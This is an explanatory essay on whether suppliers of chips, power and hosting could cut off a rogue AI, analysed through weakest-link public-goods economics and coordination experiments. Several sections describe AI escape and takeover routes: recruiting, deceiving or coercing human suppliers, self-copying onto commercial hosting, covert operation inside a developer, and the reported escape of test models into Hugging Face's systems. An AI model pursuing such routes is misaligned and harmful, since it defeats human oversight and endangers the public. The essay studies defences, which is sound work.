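# Cutting off a rogue AI when one willing supplier may be enough

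## What is the argument that a rogue AI could not be cut off?

An AI system runs only while somebody keeps its computers running. The most capable systems run on specialised chips in large data centres, which rely on grid electricity and commercial networks. People build, repair and pay for all of this. If an AI system escaped human control, people might therefore be able to stop it by refusing to supply it, without understanding how it works or what its goals are.

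A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any authority, and that people are trying to stop. The definition leaves out motives, which matters because some researchers dislike the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected to it in an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News (2026) carried in September. He said the AI agents that had recently broken out of their test environments did what their training had taught them to do. He may well be right, but such a system would still need to be stopped. Its suppliers are all the firms, states and people able to provide it with chips, power, hosting (space on a running computer), network access or payment services. Those that agree to refuse it, or are ordered to, form a withholding coalition. The coalition succeeds if it brings about isolation, meaning that the AI gets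 too little of at least one necessary input to keep operating at the scale in question.

The objection to this plan is short. Nearly every supplier has to refuse, while the AI needs only one that does not.

### What AI systems need from people

In 2022, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described losing a conflict with a powerful AI as everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts, which takes a more hopeful view, replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that killed the people who supply its power and hardware would destroy what keeps it running. Its electricity comes from a grid whose power stations are run by people and whose many parts break and need replacing. The graphics processors on which AI systems run last about five to seven years. New ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few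 key firms at each step, spread over the world, and much of the know-how is held by engineers who learned it on the job.

AI Impacts accepts that such an AI might work out how to do everything itself, but argues that without practice it would be relying on untested skills to survive, and that people would notice it practising. Manufacturing semiconductors is much easier to detect than lying about goals. Persuading or enslaving the people who have the skills would also be hard, since the AI would need all of the relevant ones, and they live in many countries. AI Impacts concedes that the argument does not apply to a system without long-term goals, which might kill everyone and itself too. A reader complained that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. This is a fair complaint about how long the dependence would last, but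 it does less to undermine the claim that the dependence exists.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, has tried to define exactly when AI systems would stop depending on people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Being able to do the necessary work is not enough to meet this definition. If people still maintained the power plants, AI systems capable of doing that work might not be able to build and deploy the robots they needed in time. According to Cotra, AI systems that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. She thought self-sufficiency was possible within five years and more likely than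 not within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10 per cent, gave 50 years as his median, and allowed a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never comes. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor, and software is improving quickly. Lee points to the robots' hands, energy use and repair bills, and to the last one per cent of many jobs, which still requires a person on site. If the AI's industry needs something from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. He also recalls reporting on delivery robots that seemed about to become common on pavements but still weren't six years later.

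Cotra and Lee's differences matter less to the question of refusal than what they share. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the present population of AI systems, and Lee did not dispute it. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observed that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. In farming, for example, the tractors would sit idle.

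The hopeful claim is right that AI systems cannot do without people, but it does not follow that they cannot do without any particular person, and it is particular people and firms who would have to refuse. The tens of millions of people in Cotra's estimate keep the grid and the chip factories running for everybody. A technician at a power station cannot withhold electricity from one program in one building while still supplying the hospital next door. A rogue AI on a rented computer would therefore benefit from the work of all these people, although hardly any of them had chosen to serve an AI. Only a much smaller group, chiefly those who run the computers and those who connect and power particular buildings, could single it out.

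Cotra thinks the risk depends on whether an AI would need a million people or a thousand, so dependence on people does not by itself guarantee safety. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she told Lee, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes very important to any scenario of AI takeover. She also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while people still did key physical work for them. Refusing to help AI systems would therefore certainly fail once they were self-sufficient, and it could fail well before then.

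### The case that one helper would do

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the objection in 2022 on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that people, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems of roughly human ability that work together to overthrow humanity. He left the question of whether AI systems would ever try this for other posts and asked only whether they could succeed, so he had to address the reply that people could unplug the servers.

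Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he does not find it very reassuring. They could recruit human allies to rent servers and property for them. He thinks a "relatively modest amount" of property safe from shutdown could house a huge population of AI systems, which could then earn money, win more allies and buy more computers. If the world already used AI everywhere, most of it would run in a few concentrated places that people could attack or shut down, so the AI systems would need a base of their own. Karnofsky is hardly more reassured by a cautious world that had run very few AI systems, because a great deal of computing power would then be available to anyone able to buy or rent it. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of dry tinder waiting for sparks to describe this situation. On this view, limiting the use of AI does not by itself reduce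 the number of possible suppliers.

Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative, and they depend heavily on what counts as "modest", which in turn depends on how much computing power a capable AI needs. To those who expect people to act in time, he also replies that civil wars and revolutions give warning signs too, yet people go from not fighting to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. One reader objected that a civil war sets many competing interests against each other, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for virtually everyone, so people would have reason to unite. The same reader doubted that this objection was strong, given how humanity has handled other global problems. The doubt seems right, partly because of that record and partly because a supplier might still serve the AI out of fear, or without knowing whom it is serving, even if nearly everyone would be better off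 with the AI stopped.

In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, made a similar case to the Associated Press in the report that Boston 25 News carried. He imagined an AI system that gets itself running on a commercial provider's hardware and no longer depends on its developer's machines. There would be "no one to turn you off", either because the AI was paying for the service or because the people paying did not know it was there. It could then spread further. Aguirre's version needs only a provider that keeps serving its customers as usual, whereas Karnofsky's needs somebody whom the AI has won over.

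Taken literally, though, Aguirre's phrase is too strong. In his example, the power to switch the system off passes from the developer to the owner of the new hardware, who has no reason to use it until somebody provides one.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the same reporters that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely any time soon, because the current smart models need massive data centres just to run and very little infrastructure anywhere could host them. But he accepted the logic of the worry. If a model could copy itself onto other systems, he said, people might shut it down in one place after another while it reappeared in Russia, where they could not reach it. He and Aguirre disagree about how many suppliers there are and how much an AI would need from each, and both facts can change.

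### Switching off and cutting off

Talk of an "off switch" conflates two operations. A developer can stop a model on its own machines without anyone's agreement, no matter how many other firms could have hosted it. Cutting off an AI that runs elsewhere requires many parties to act, some of whom may never have heard of the developer. The objection concerns only this second operation.

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each company acted on what it controlled, so the response was not a case of coordinated withholding. OpenAI (2026) reported that Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI halted its test runs and quarantined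 the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of the system mainly responsible.

Cutting off an AI is simpler for one actor than for several acting together, but it can still go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that the off switch is often a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure. They say it works if people identify the danger in time, can reach the components involved, and do not create a greater hazard by stopping the activity. A firm that relies on an AI for essential services may have the legal right to stop it but find that disrupting those services would do too much harm. A bill described in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* would require developers to keep the technical means of halting their models, but such a law could leave this difficulty in place.

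A developer may also be supplying a rogue AI without knowing it. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the July incident, expected AI agents to become able to sustain a covert operation inside an AI company, and put the likely date about six months away. In that case, only the developer could cut off the AI, and its refusal alone would be enough, but it would have no reason to refuse while the operation stayed hidden.

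Once the AI runs on other people's machines, a government could try to act for everyone by having the power cut. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. They would first have to find the machines. Backup generation on site might then keep the data centre running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. If private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts. The study covers only one country and one input, electricity, so it does not show that governments are powerless. It does suggest that a fast response in the United States would currently depend largely on firms choosing to refuse, which is the response that the objection predicts will fail.

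### Willing, deceived and coerced suppliers

A defector is a supplier that serves the AI while the coalition refuses to, and it may do so unknowingly. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky's list of ways AI systems could gain allies includes deception, threats, and honest promises that the AI systems will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. Suppliers who respond to these methods have little in common beyond the service they provide.

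A willing supplier knows what it is serving and prefers to continue, whether for money, out of conviction, or because it expects the AI to win. A deceived supplier believes it has an ordinary customer. This group also includes the owner of a computer that the AI has broken into, who hosts the AI without knowing it. A coerced supplier knows what it is serving and would like to refuse, but fears the consequences. Karnofsky thinks threats might work even on political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AI systems.

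A supplier can be deceived into helping a rogue AI. It may have sincerely promised the coalition that it would refuse rogue AI systems, and still serve one every day without knowing it. The number of suppliers who would want to help is therefore a poor estimate of how many will. People who find the objection far-fetched often overlook this because they think only of willing suppliers.

The remedies also differ. A deceived supplier stops once somebody shows it convincing evidence of who its customer is, though by then the AI may have found another host. A coerced supplier needs protection from the threat. Neither evidence nor protection helps with a willing supplier, so others have to outbid the AI, punish the supplier or take its machines away. Aguirre's example involves deception, or at least ignorance, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that the AI would keep running until somebody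 noticed.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Karnofsky nor Aguirre sets the objection out step by step. It can be put like this:

1. Isolation requires every capable supplier to refuse.
2. One defector keeps the AI running.
3. With many suppliers, at least one will defect.
4. What that defector provides is enough for the AI to be dangerous.

If all four are true, a withholding coalition cannot protect anyone from a rogue AI, however many members it has. The first two mean that the problem follows what economists call the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest individual contribution determines how much of a shared good everyone gets.

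These first two premises are logically very close, because if one defector keeps the AI running whatever anyone else does, then only universal refusal will isolate it. But different facts could undermine them. The first fails if someone can make up for a missing refusal. For example, a hosting firm that serves the AI buys electricity and a network connection from other companies, and it operates on some state's territory. If those companies cut the firm off, or the police seize its machines, the AI is isolated even though one supplier never refused. The second premise can fail without any such intervention, because the defector may be too small or may offer the wrong thing, such as electricity but no computer.

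The third premise is a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence Karnofsky and Aguirre offer for it is that one can easily imagine it coming true. It becomes more plausible as the number of independent suppliers grows, and less plausible if Thickstun is right that very few places could host the most capable models, or if suppliers follow orders instead of each deciding for themselves. The premise also doesn't specify when a supplier would defect, and one that defects a year after the coalition forms would not help an AI that needed a host in the first week.

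The fourth premise can be false while the other three are true, because an AI may have enough to keep running without having enough to be dangerous. Keeping one copy running presumably takes far less than threatening a country would. Karnofsky answers that the base may be modest at first, but the AI systems in it earn money and buy more. However, relying on growth weakens the objection. Unless the first defector can meet all of the growing demand, the AI has to find a second supplier and then a third, each willing, deceived or coerced, which gives the people trying to stop it more to notice. So although one supplier may be enough to keep a rogue AI running, the kind of growth Karnofsky describes would probably require many.

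## Why is isolating an AI called a weakest-link problem?

The name comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less of it for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who did not pay. A dike is a common example, because it protects every house behind it, including those of people who contributed nothing. Isolating a rogue AI would also be a public good. If a dangerous system stopped running, everyone it threatened would be safer, whether or not they had given up any business to stop it.

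People benefit from a public good whether or not they contribute to it, so each of them may leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding, and it is the usual reason they expect people to provide too little of such goods. They had traditionally assumed that the amount provided was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that contributions can combine in other ways, and that the temptation to free-ride depends on how they combine.

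### Sum, minimum and maximum

Hirshleifer compared three rules. In the formulas below, x is what each person contributes and X is the amount of the good that everybody gets.

| Rule | Formula | Result of contributing 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = Σx | 16 |
| Weakest-link | X = min x | 2 |
| Best-shot | X = max x | 9 |

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates all three with a city's defences. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest part, only the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

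Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds the dike along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so nobody gains by building higher than the least careful neighbour.

The economist Michael Brooks points out a flaw in the example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. An islander could build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland boundary. Brooks imagines a square island split between two people. Each needs two side-lengths of dike if his neighbour also protects the coast, and three if he wants to be safe alone. The longer dike costs more, but it means he doesn't have to depend on his neighbour.

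Brooks's objection applies only partly to AI. A supplier cannot isolate an AI for itself alone. But the purpose of isolation is safety, and a state might get some of that privately, for instance by hardening its own computer networks. A state that trusted its own defenses would have less reason to make its suppliers refuse to supply the AI.

Some cases fall between the summation and weakest-link rules. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that the strict weakest-link and best-shot rules seldom fit the problems that countries face together. They prefer milder versions, which they trace to work by Richard Cornes and by Sandler in the 1990s. Under one of these, the weaker-link rule, the smallest contribution counts most, the next smallest counts somewhat less, and so on.

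A formula in Hirshleifer (1985), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, covers the whole range. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This is the summation rule if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Falling weights give a rule in between. For example, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 produce 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75.

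Arce and Sandler classify efforts to stop the smuggling of endangered species as a weaker-link good. One careless port does a lot of damage, but inspections at other ports still catch some smugglers. Refusing to supply an AI might work similarly, because other firms' refusals could slow the AI down or raise its costs even if one firm kept selling. The strict weakest-link rule applies only if that one firm can meet the AI's whole requirement, meaning the least amount of an input it needs for a stated purpose, such as survival or growth.

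### The same fact seen from two sides

The coalition faces a weakest-link problem, but the AI does not. Let s be the support that a supplier gives the AI, measured as a share of its requirement, so that s = 1 covers everything and s = 0 covers nothing. The supplier's refusal is then x = 1 − s. Under the weakest-link rule, the coalition achieves only as much isolation as its least thorough member provides:

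isolation = min x = min (1 − s) = 1 − max s

The last step holds because the supplier that refuses least also supports the AI most. If three suppliers give support of 0, 0.1 and 0.7, their refusals are 1, 0.9 and 0.3. The smallest refusal, 0.3, is 1 minus the largest support, 0.7. The coalition's weakest-link problem is therefore a best-shot problem for the AI, which needs one good supplier and gains nothing from the others.

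Economists have studied a very similar problem with a human adversary. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) starts with two countries that want to keep advanced weapons away from a common enemy. The enemy tries whichever source is less well guarded, so adding guards at the other achieves nothing. Karnofsky's objection has the same structure, with computing power in place of weapons.

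The equation also shows why people who accept the objection worry about the spread of computing power. A new supplier can raise the largest s or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Under the strict rule, therefore, adding suppliers never makes isolation easier.

However, the equation assumes that the AI relies on its best supplier alone. If the AI can combine what several suppliers provide, the coalition isolates it less than the equation suggests. Two suppliers that each cover 40 per cent of the requirement would leave the AI only 20 per cent short, whereas the equation gives 60 per cent. But if the only willing supplier could cover just 5 per cent of the requirement, the AI would still be 95 per cent isolated.

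### When refusing is worth it

Suppose each supplier either refuses completely or is ready to sell the AI everything it needs. Isolating the AI is worth B to each supplier, and refusing costs a supplier c, mostly in lost income. A supplier that refuses gets B − c if all the others refuse too, but −c if any of them sells, because it has lost the income and the AI is still running. A supplier that sells gets 0, the baseline.

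An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium in game theory, if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. When c is less than B for every supplier, universal refusal is stable, since a supplier that switched to selling would end up with nothing instead of a gain of B − c. Universal selling is also stable, because a supplier that refused on its own would lose c and achieve nothing. If some suppliers refuse while others sell, the outcome is unstable, because those refusing would do better to stop.

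Brooks reproduces a textbook version of this game with two players, a benefit (B) of 2 and a cost (c) of 1. In its third equilibrium, each player contributes with a probability of c/B, or one half. A player is indifferent when the other contributes with that probability, and should contribute if they think the other is more likely than not to do so.

The same calculation works for any number of suppliers. If p is the chance that all the others refuse, refusing brings a supplier pB − c on average, so it should refuse whenever p is greater than c/B. If c is a tenth of B, the supplier needs to be more than 10 per cent confident that the others will all refuse, but if c is nine tenths of B, it needs to be more than 90 per cent confident. Suppliers can therefore distrust each other a good deal and still all refuse, as long as c is small compared with B.

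If even one supplier has a cost greater than B, that supplier will sell no matter what the others do. The others can foresee this, so they have no reason to refuse, and the only stable outcome left is for every supplier to sell.

Suppose three suppliers, P, Q and R, each value isolating the AI at 10. By refusing to sell to it, P would lose 2, Q would lose 3 and R would lose 12. If all three refused, the benefits would total 30 and the losses 17, leaving the group 13 better off. P would be 8 better off and Q 7, but R would be 2 worse off, so R sells. That ends the isolation, and P and Q would now get nothing in return for their losses. They sell too, and everyone ends up with 0.

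Nobody in this example is on the AI's side, and R values isolation as much as the others do. R sells only because its share of the benefit does not cover its cost. P and Q could solve the problem by paying R 1.5 each, which would leave all three better off. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, cite a 1990 argument by Simon Vicary that donors may make such payments purely out of self-interest. They also describe later work by Vicary and Sandler on two countries that first decide how much money to transfer and then how much to contribute to the public good. When both are equally efficient at producing the good, giving money can leave them better off than contributing directly on the other's behalf.

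The cost of refusing also probably rises as more suppliers refuse, because the AI should be willing to pay more to those that remain. The last one left can charge whatever the AI can afford. R's cost might have been 4 when the AI could choose among several suppliers and risen to 12 once P and Q refused. Universal refusal therefore requires each supplier's cost to stay below B even when it is the only possible seller. This condition is harder to meet than the ordinary market price would suggest.

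### Why free riding is the smaller problem

Hirshleifer drew a fairly hopeful conclusion about weakest-link goods, even though all this seems to support the objection. He held that people come closer to providing enough of a good under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, and that the shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, give the same ranking for free riding before testing it in the laboratory.

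Nobody can free-ride on the efforts of others when the smallest effort decides what everyone gets. Suppose each of three suppliers loses 4 by refusing to sell to the AI. If the summation rule applied and each refusal were worth 3 to every supplier, each would get 9 − 4 = 5 when all three refused. A supplier that sold while the other two refused would get 6, so it would sell. Now suppose the three refusals together are worth 9 to every supplier, but nothing if any one is missing. Selling would then reduce a supplier's gain from 5 to 0, so it has good reason to refuse if it expects the others to do so.

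Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community may survive only if everyone does their duty. Suppliers that recognised a rogue AI as a threat to themselves would be in a similar position. The objection is that a single failure ruins everything, but that also gives every supplier a strong motive not to be the one that fails.

Varian's calculations show that having more contributors does not by itself make things worse. He supposes that each of n people values success at 1 and loses 1 for each unit of effort. P′ is the amount by which one more unit raises the chance of success. Under the summation rule, though, a person acting alone stops when P′ = 1, while the group would want that person to continue until nP′ = 1, because every extra unit benefits all n people. The gap between these two levels of effort therefore widens as the group grows.

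Under the weakest-link rule, one more unit of protection requires one more unit from each of the n suppliers. If each supplier gains P′ from the added protection, the group gains nP′ at a cost of n. The two are equal when P′ = 1, which is also where each supplier would choose to stop. Identical suppliers that trusted one another could therefore do as well as possible whether there were five of them or five thousand. A large number of suppliers is not enough to support the pessimistic conclusion. They must also differ in what refusing costs them, distrust one another or disagree about the danger.

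Differences in cost matter because what is best for the group depends on the average cost, while what the group can achieve voluntarily depends on the highest. Varian shows this for contributors with unequal costs, and P, Q and R fit the pattern. Their average cost is about 5.7, well below the benefit of 10, but R's cost of 12 is above it. If costs vary at random, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost, so reliability falls as the group grows. Under the summation rule, reliability rises with group size because a larger group is also more likely to include someone with a low cost. Varian's result gives some support to the objection's emphasis on numbers, provided that the suppliers really are varied.

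Distrust can ruin the coalition even when every supplier would gain if all of them refused. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, allow contributions of any size and find a continuous range of equilibria, from nothing up to the level the least keen contributor would prefer. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest, since everyone prefers it, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this.

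Varian points out that if people contribute in turn and can see what those before them did, only the best equilibrium remains. Suppose again that every supplier's cost is below B. The last supplier, seeing that all the others have refused, will refuse as well. The supplier before it can predict this and so refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier supplier, back to the first. A coalition might therefore do better to have suppliers announce their refusals one at a time than all at once. But each supplier must know whether the earlier ones really have refused, so secret sales would undermine the argument.

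Disagreement about the danger has much the same effect as a high cost, because each supplier acts on its own estimate of B. If Q thought the danger only a fifth as great as P does, it would value isolation at 2 and would sell, because refusing costs it 3. The calculation also covers two of the kinds of defector in Karnofsky's scenario. A threat from the AI raises a coerced supplier's c. A willing supplier that expects the AI to reward it may give B a negative value, and would then sell even if refusing were free. The calculation does not cover a deceived supplier, because that supplier does not know it has a choice.

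The hopeful result also depends on the weakest-link rule being strict. In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link examples, each of two countries can contribute one unit at a cost of 2. A single contribution is worth 3 to each country, and two contributions are worth 4 to each. Once one country has contributed, the other would gain only 1 by spending 2, so it doesn't contribute. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for the other to contribute, and free riding returns.

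If a coalition to isolate a rogue AI can tolerate a few defectors, any one supplier's refusal to deal with the AI makes little difference, so each supplier has an excuse to defect. A coalition that needs every supplier is fragile, but its members have stronger reasons to stay in it.

### When costs are private

So far each supplier has known what refusing costs the others. In practice, a hosting firm might not know how badly a foreign competitor needs a new customer. In Barbieri and Malueg's model of this situation, each contributor knows its own cost per unit but only the probabilities of the others' possible costs. The smallest contribution still determines what all of them get.

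Contributing nothing is always an equilibrium in this model, just as universal selling was in the yes-or-no game. Barbieri and Malueg also identify the best equilibrium and find that even this one falls short of what the contributors could achieve. An extra unit of effort is useful only if everybody else contributes at least as much. A contributor therefore multiplies the benefit of the extra unit by the chance that this will happen. In the cases where contributions fall steadily as costs rise, the best equilibrium satisfies

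v′(g) × H(c) = c

Here v′(g) is the benefit of one more unit when the contribution is g, and H(c) is the chance that none of the others has a cost above c. If contributors with costs below the maximum knew they could rely on the others, they would contribute more, up to the point where v′(g) equals c. Each holds back because someone else may have a high cost, even when no one does.

The effect can be large. In Barbieri and Malueg's main worked example, an amount G of the good is worth G − ½G² to each person. Their formulas allow a cost distribution that runs from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.2, where half of all contributors have costs below about 0.06. For that distribution, the formulas give these average amounts of the good, on a scale where 1 is what somebody with no costs would want.

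| Number of contributors | Costs private | Costs known to all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 |

With five contributors, even the best equilibrium provides nothing, although anyone with a cost below 1 would contribute something if they were sure the others would too. This supports the objection more strongly than anything in the simple game does, because it requires neither a supplier like R nor bad intentions. The exact figures depend on the distribution chosen, and the model allows contributions of any size, whereas a firm asked to cut off a customer has something closer to a yes-or-no choice. But a supplier in the yes-or-no game also has to multiply B by the chance that everyone else refuses, so the same caution should reduce refusals there.

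Barbieri and Malueg show that contributors can avoid the loss completely if they can tell each other their exact costs beforehand. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, and the group does as well as if everyone had known the costs from the start. Vague statements are much less useful. A contributor that can say only whether its costs are likely to be low or high will want to say low either way, to get the others to contribute more, so they have no reason to believe it. A general pledge to refuse rogue AI systems may have the same weakness, since a firm that would be ruined by refusing can sign it as easily as one that would lose almost nothing.

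The published version, Barbieri and Malueg (2019), *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, adds that everybody benefits if even one contributor's costs are likely to be lower. It also shows that making contributors more alike can leave them worse off, even though similar costs might be expected to make coordination easier. A wide spread of costs is therefore not always bad for a coalition, because it may include more suppliers that can refuse at very low cost.

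Honest disclosure works in this model because everyone wants the public good and differs only in how much they would pay for it. A supplier that would lose money by refusing to supply the AI may well admit this, especially if the others might then help. But a supplier that hoped to profit from the AI's success would have a strong incentive to claim that refusing cost it nothing and then sell to it in secret.

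## Do groups manage weakest-link tasks in experiments?

Economists have tested the weakest-link rule in the laboratory since the 1980s, usually with students playing for small sums. In theory, people have little reason to free-ride under this rule, but a group may still fail if each member fears that another will contribute too little. The experiments give some idea of how often groups fail this way and what helps them succeed.

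In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute under the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When people contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. When everyone submitted sealed bids at the same time, they moved only part of the way towards the theoretical ideal. This fits Varian's argument that contributors who can see what others have given should reach the best equilibrium.

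*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports that this early success came in groups of only two. Larger groups have done much worse.

### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used what economists now call the minimum-effort game. Each player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which represents effort. Everyone then learns the lowest number that anybody picked, and each player earns

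payoff = $0.20 × lowest effort − $0.10 × own effort + $0.60

The table gives the payoffs for three of the seven choices. The dashes mark impossible cases, since the lowest effort can't be higher than the player's own.

| Own effort | Lowest effort 7 | Lowest effort 4 | Lowest effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

A player never gains by picking a number higher than the lowest in the group, so any number is an equilibrium if everyone picks it. The players would all be best off if everyone picked 7. If the players were suppliers, 7 would stand for completely refusing to serve a rogue AI and 1 for serving it as usual.

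*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) summarises the results of experiments by Van Huyck and his colleagues. In all seven of their groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third. Of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached a lowest effort of 7. The paper also combines these results with those of later experiments, comparing the lowest effort in the fifth round.

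| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Some of these samples are tiny, but the pattern is clear, and much of the drop in coordination comes with adding a third player. Riedl and colleagues cite two studies in which even pairs could fail if effort was expensive enough or if people kept changing partners.

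### Why one cautious player is enough

Suppose each player chooses between 7 and 1. Choosing 7 costs 60 cents more and brings an extra $1.20 if all the others choose it too. By the c/B rule from the supplier game, a player needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that all the others will choose 7 for it to be worth choosing.

Very few cautious people are enough to make a large group fail this test. Riedl and colleagues used the same payoffs with groups of eight, and in the first round 64 per cent of players chose 7 while 11 per cent chose 1. At that rate, the chance that none of a player's partners chooses 1 is 89 per cent with one partner but only about 20 per cent with 14. A player with 14 partners therefore has good reason to choose a low number too, even though most of the 14 are probably willing to cooperate.

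Effort then tends to fall. If the lowest effort in the first round was 4, anyone who chose 7 earned 70 cents and could have earned $1.00 by choosing 4. Those players lower their effort in the next round, and some may go down to 3 in case somebody else does. Weber describes this with a model in which players move part of the way from their own last choice towards the group's last minimum, with some random variation. One player can lower the minimum, but it rises only if everyone at that level moves up. A player who tries 7 alone in a group stuck at 1 earns 10 cents instead of 70. None of the large groups in Weber's table recovered after falling to 1.

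Medium-sized groups sometimes succeed if they have enough time. Riedl and colleagues let eight groups of eight play for 30 rounds, and three coordinated on 7 for a long stretch in the middle. Four others fell towards 1, and none of the groups of 24 succeeded.

### Growing the group and raising the reward

Weber suspected that large firms and communities manage to coordinate because most of them started small. He tested this with groups of 12 students, subtracting 40 cents from every payoff in the game, so a player who chose an effort of 7 lost 30 cents if anyone else chose 1. In five sessions all 12 played from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time.

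In another 12 sessions, two people played together for several rounds while the other ten waited. The others then joined, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort anyone had chosen in each earlier round. In the other three, they had waited in a separate room and knew nothing about what had happened.

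Three of the nine informed groups kept their lowest effort at 7 as they grew to 12 people. One stayed at 5 and another at 3. The other four ended up at 1, but only once they had more than nine members. All three uninformed groups were at 1 by the time they had eight members. At least six of the ten entrants in each session chose a number below 7 the first time they played, so no single newcomer was to blame.

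Slow growth helps, but only if newcomers can see that the existing members have cooperated, and even then it often fails. The evidence is fairly weak when each group counts as one observation, since the difference between slow-growing groups with informed newcomers and groups that started at full size is only just significant at the 10 per cent level. In a related experiment that Weber describes, four participants acted as managers and decided how fast to grow their groups. All four grew them too fast, and the lowest effort fell. Two started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 members with a lowest effort of 6 or 7.

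Making success more valuable can also help a group. In the formula above, a unit of effort costs 10 cents and can earn 20. If it could earn 40, a player choosing between 7 and 1 would need only 25 per cent confidence that everyone else would choose 7.

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) tested whether raising rewards improves coordination. They started with low rewards, under which groups typically settled on a poor outcome, and then raised them. Coordination improved, but large increases worked no better than small ones. According to Riedl and colleagues, the groups had four members and the improvement usually stopped short of full cooperation. Lowering the rewards again after a group had reached a higher level of coordination did not change people's behaviour much.

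The confidence calculation doesn't explain this, because it implies that a larger reward should help more. Perhaps any visible change prompts everyone to try again together, and success then gives them reason to trust each other. If so, modest and temporary compensation might be enough to start a coalition of suppliers. It would not be enough for a supplier that lost more by refusing to supply the AI than it gained from the AI's isolation. No player in these games faced such a loss once the others cooperated.

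### Choosing partners

The most successful remedy lets people avoid those who contribute little. Riedl and colleagues had students at Maastricht University choose an effort level and name the people they wanted to interact with. Two players interacted only if each had named the other. A player's benefit depended on the lowest effort among the player and these partners. Players received the usual payoff multiplied by the share of the group they interacted with.

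Suppose that seven players in a group of eight choose 7 and the eighth chooses 4. The best payoff in the experiment is 130 points, but one of the seven who interacts with everyone earns 70. A player who drops the eighth player keeps six of seven possible partners and earns 6/7 × 130, or about 111. If all seven drop the eighth player, that player earns nothing.

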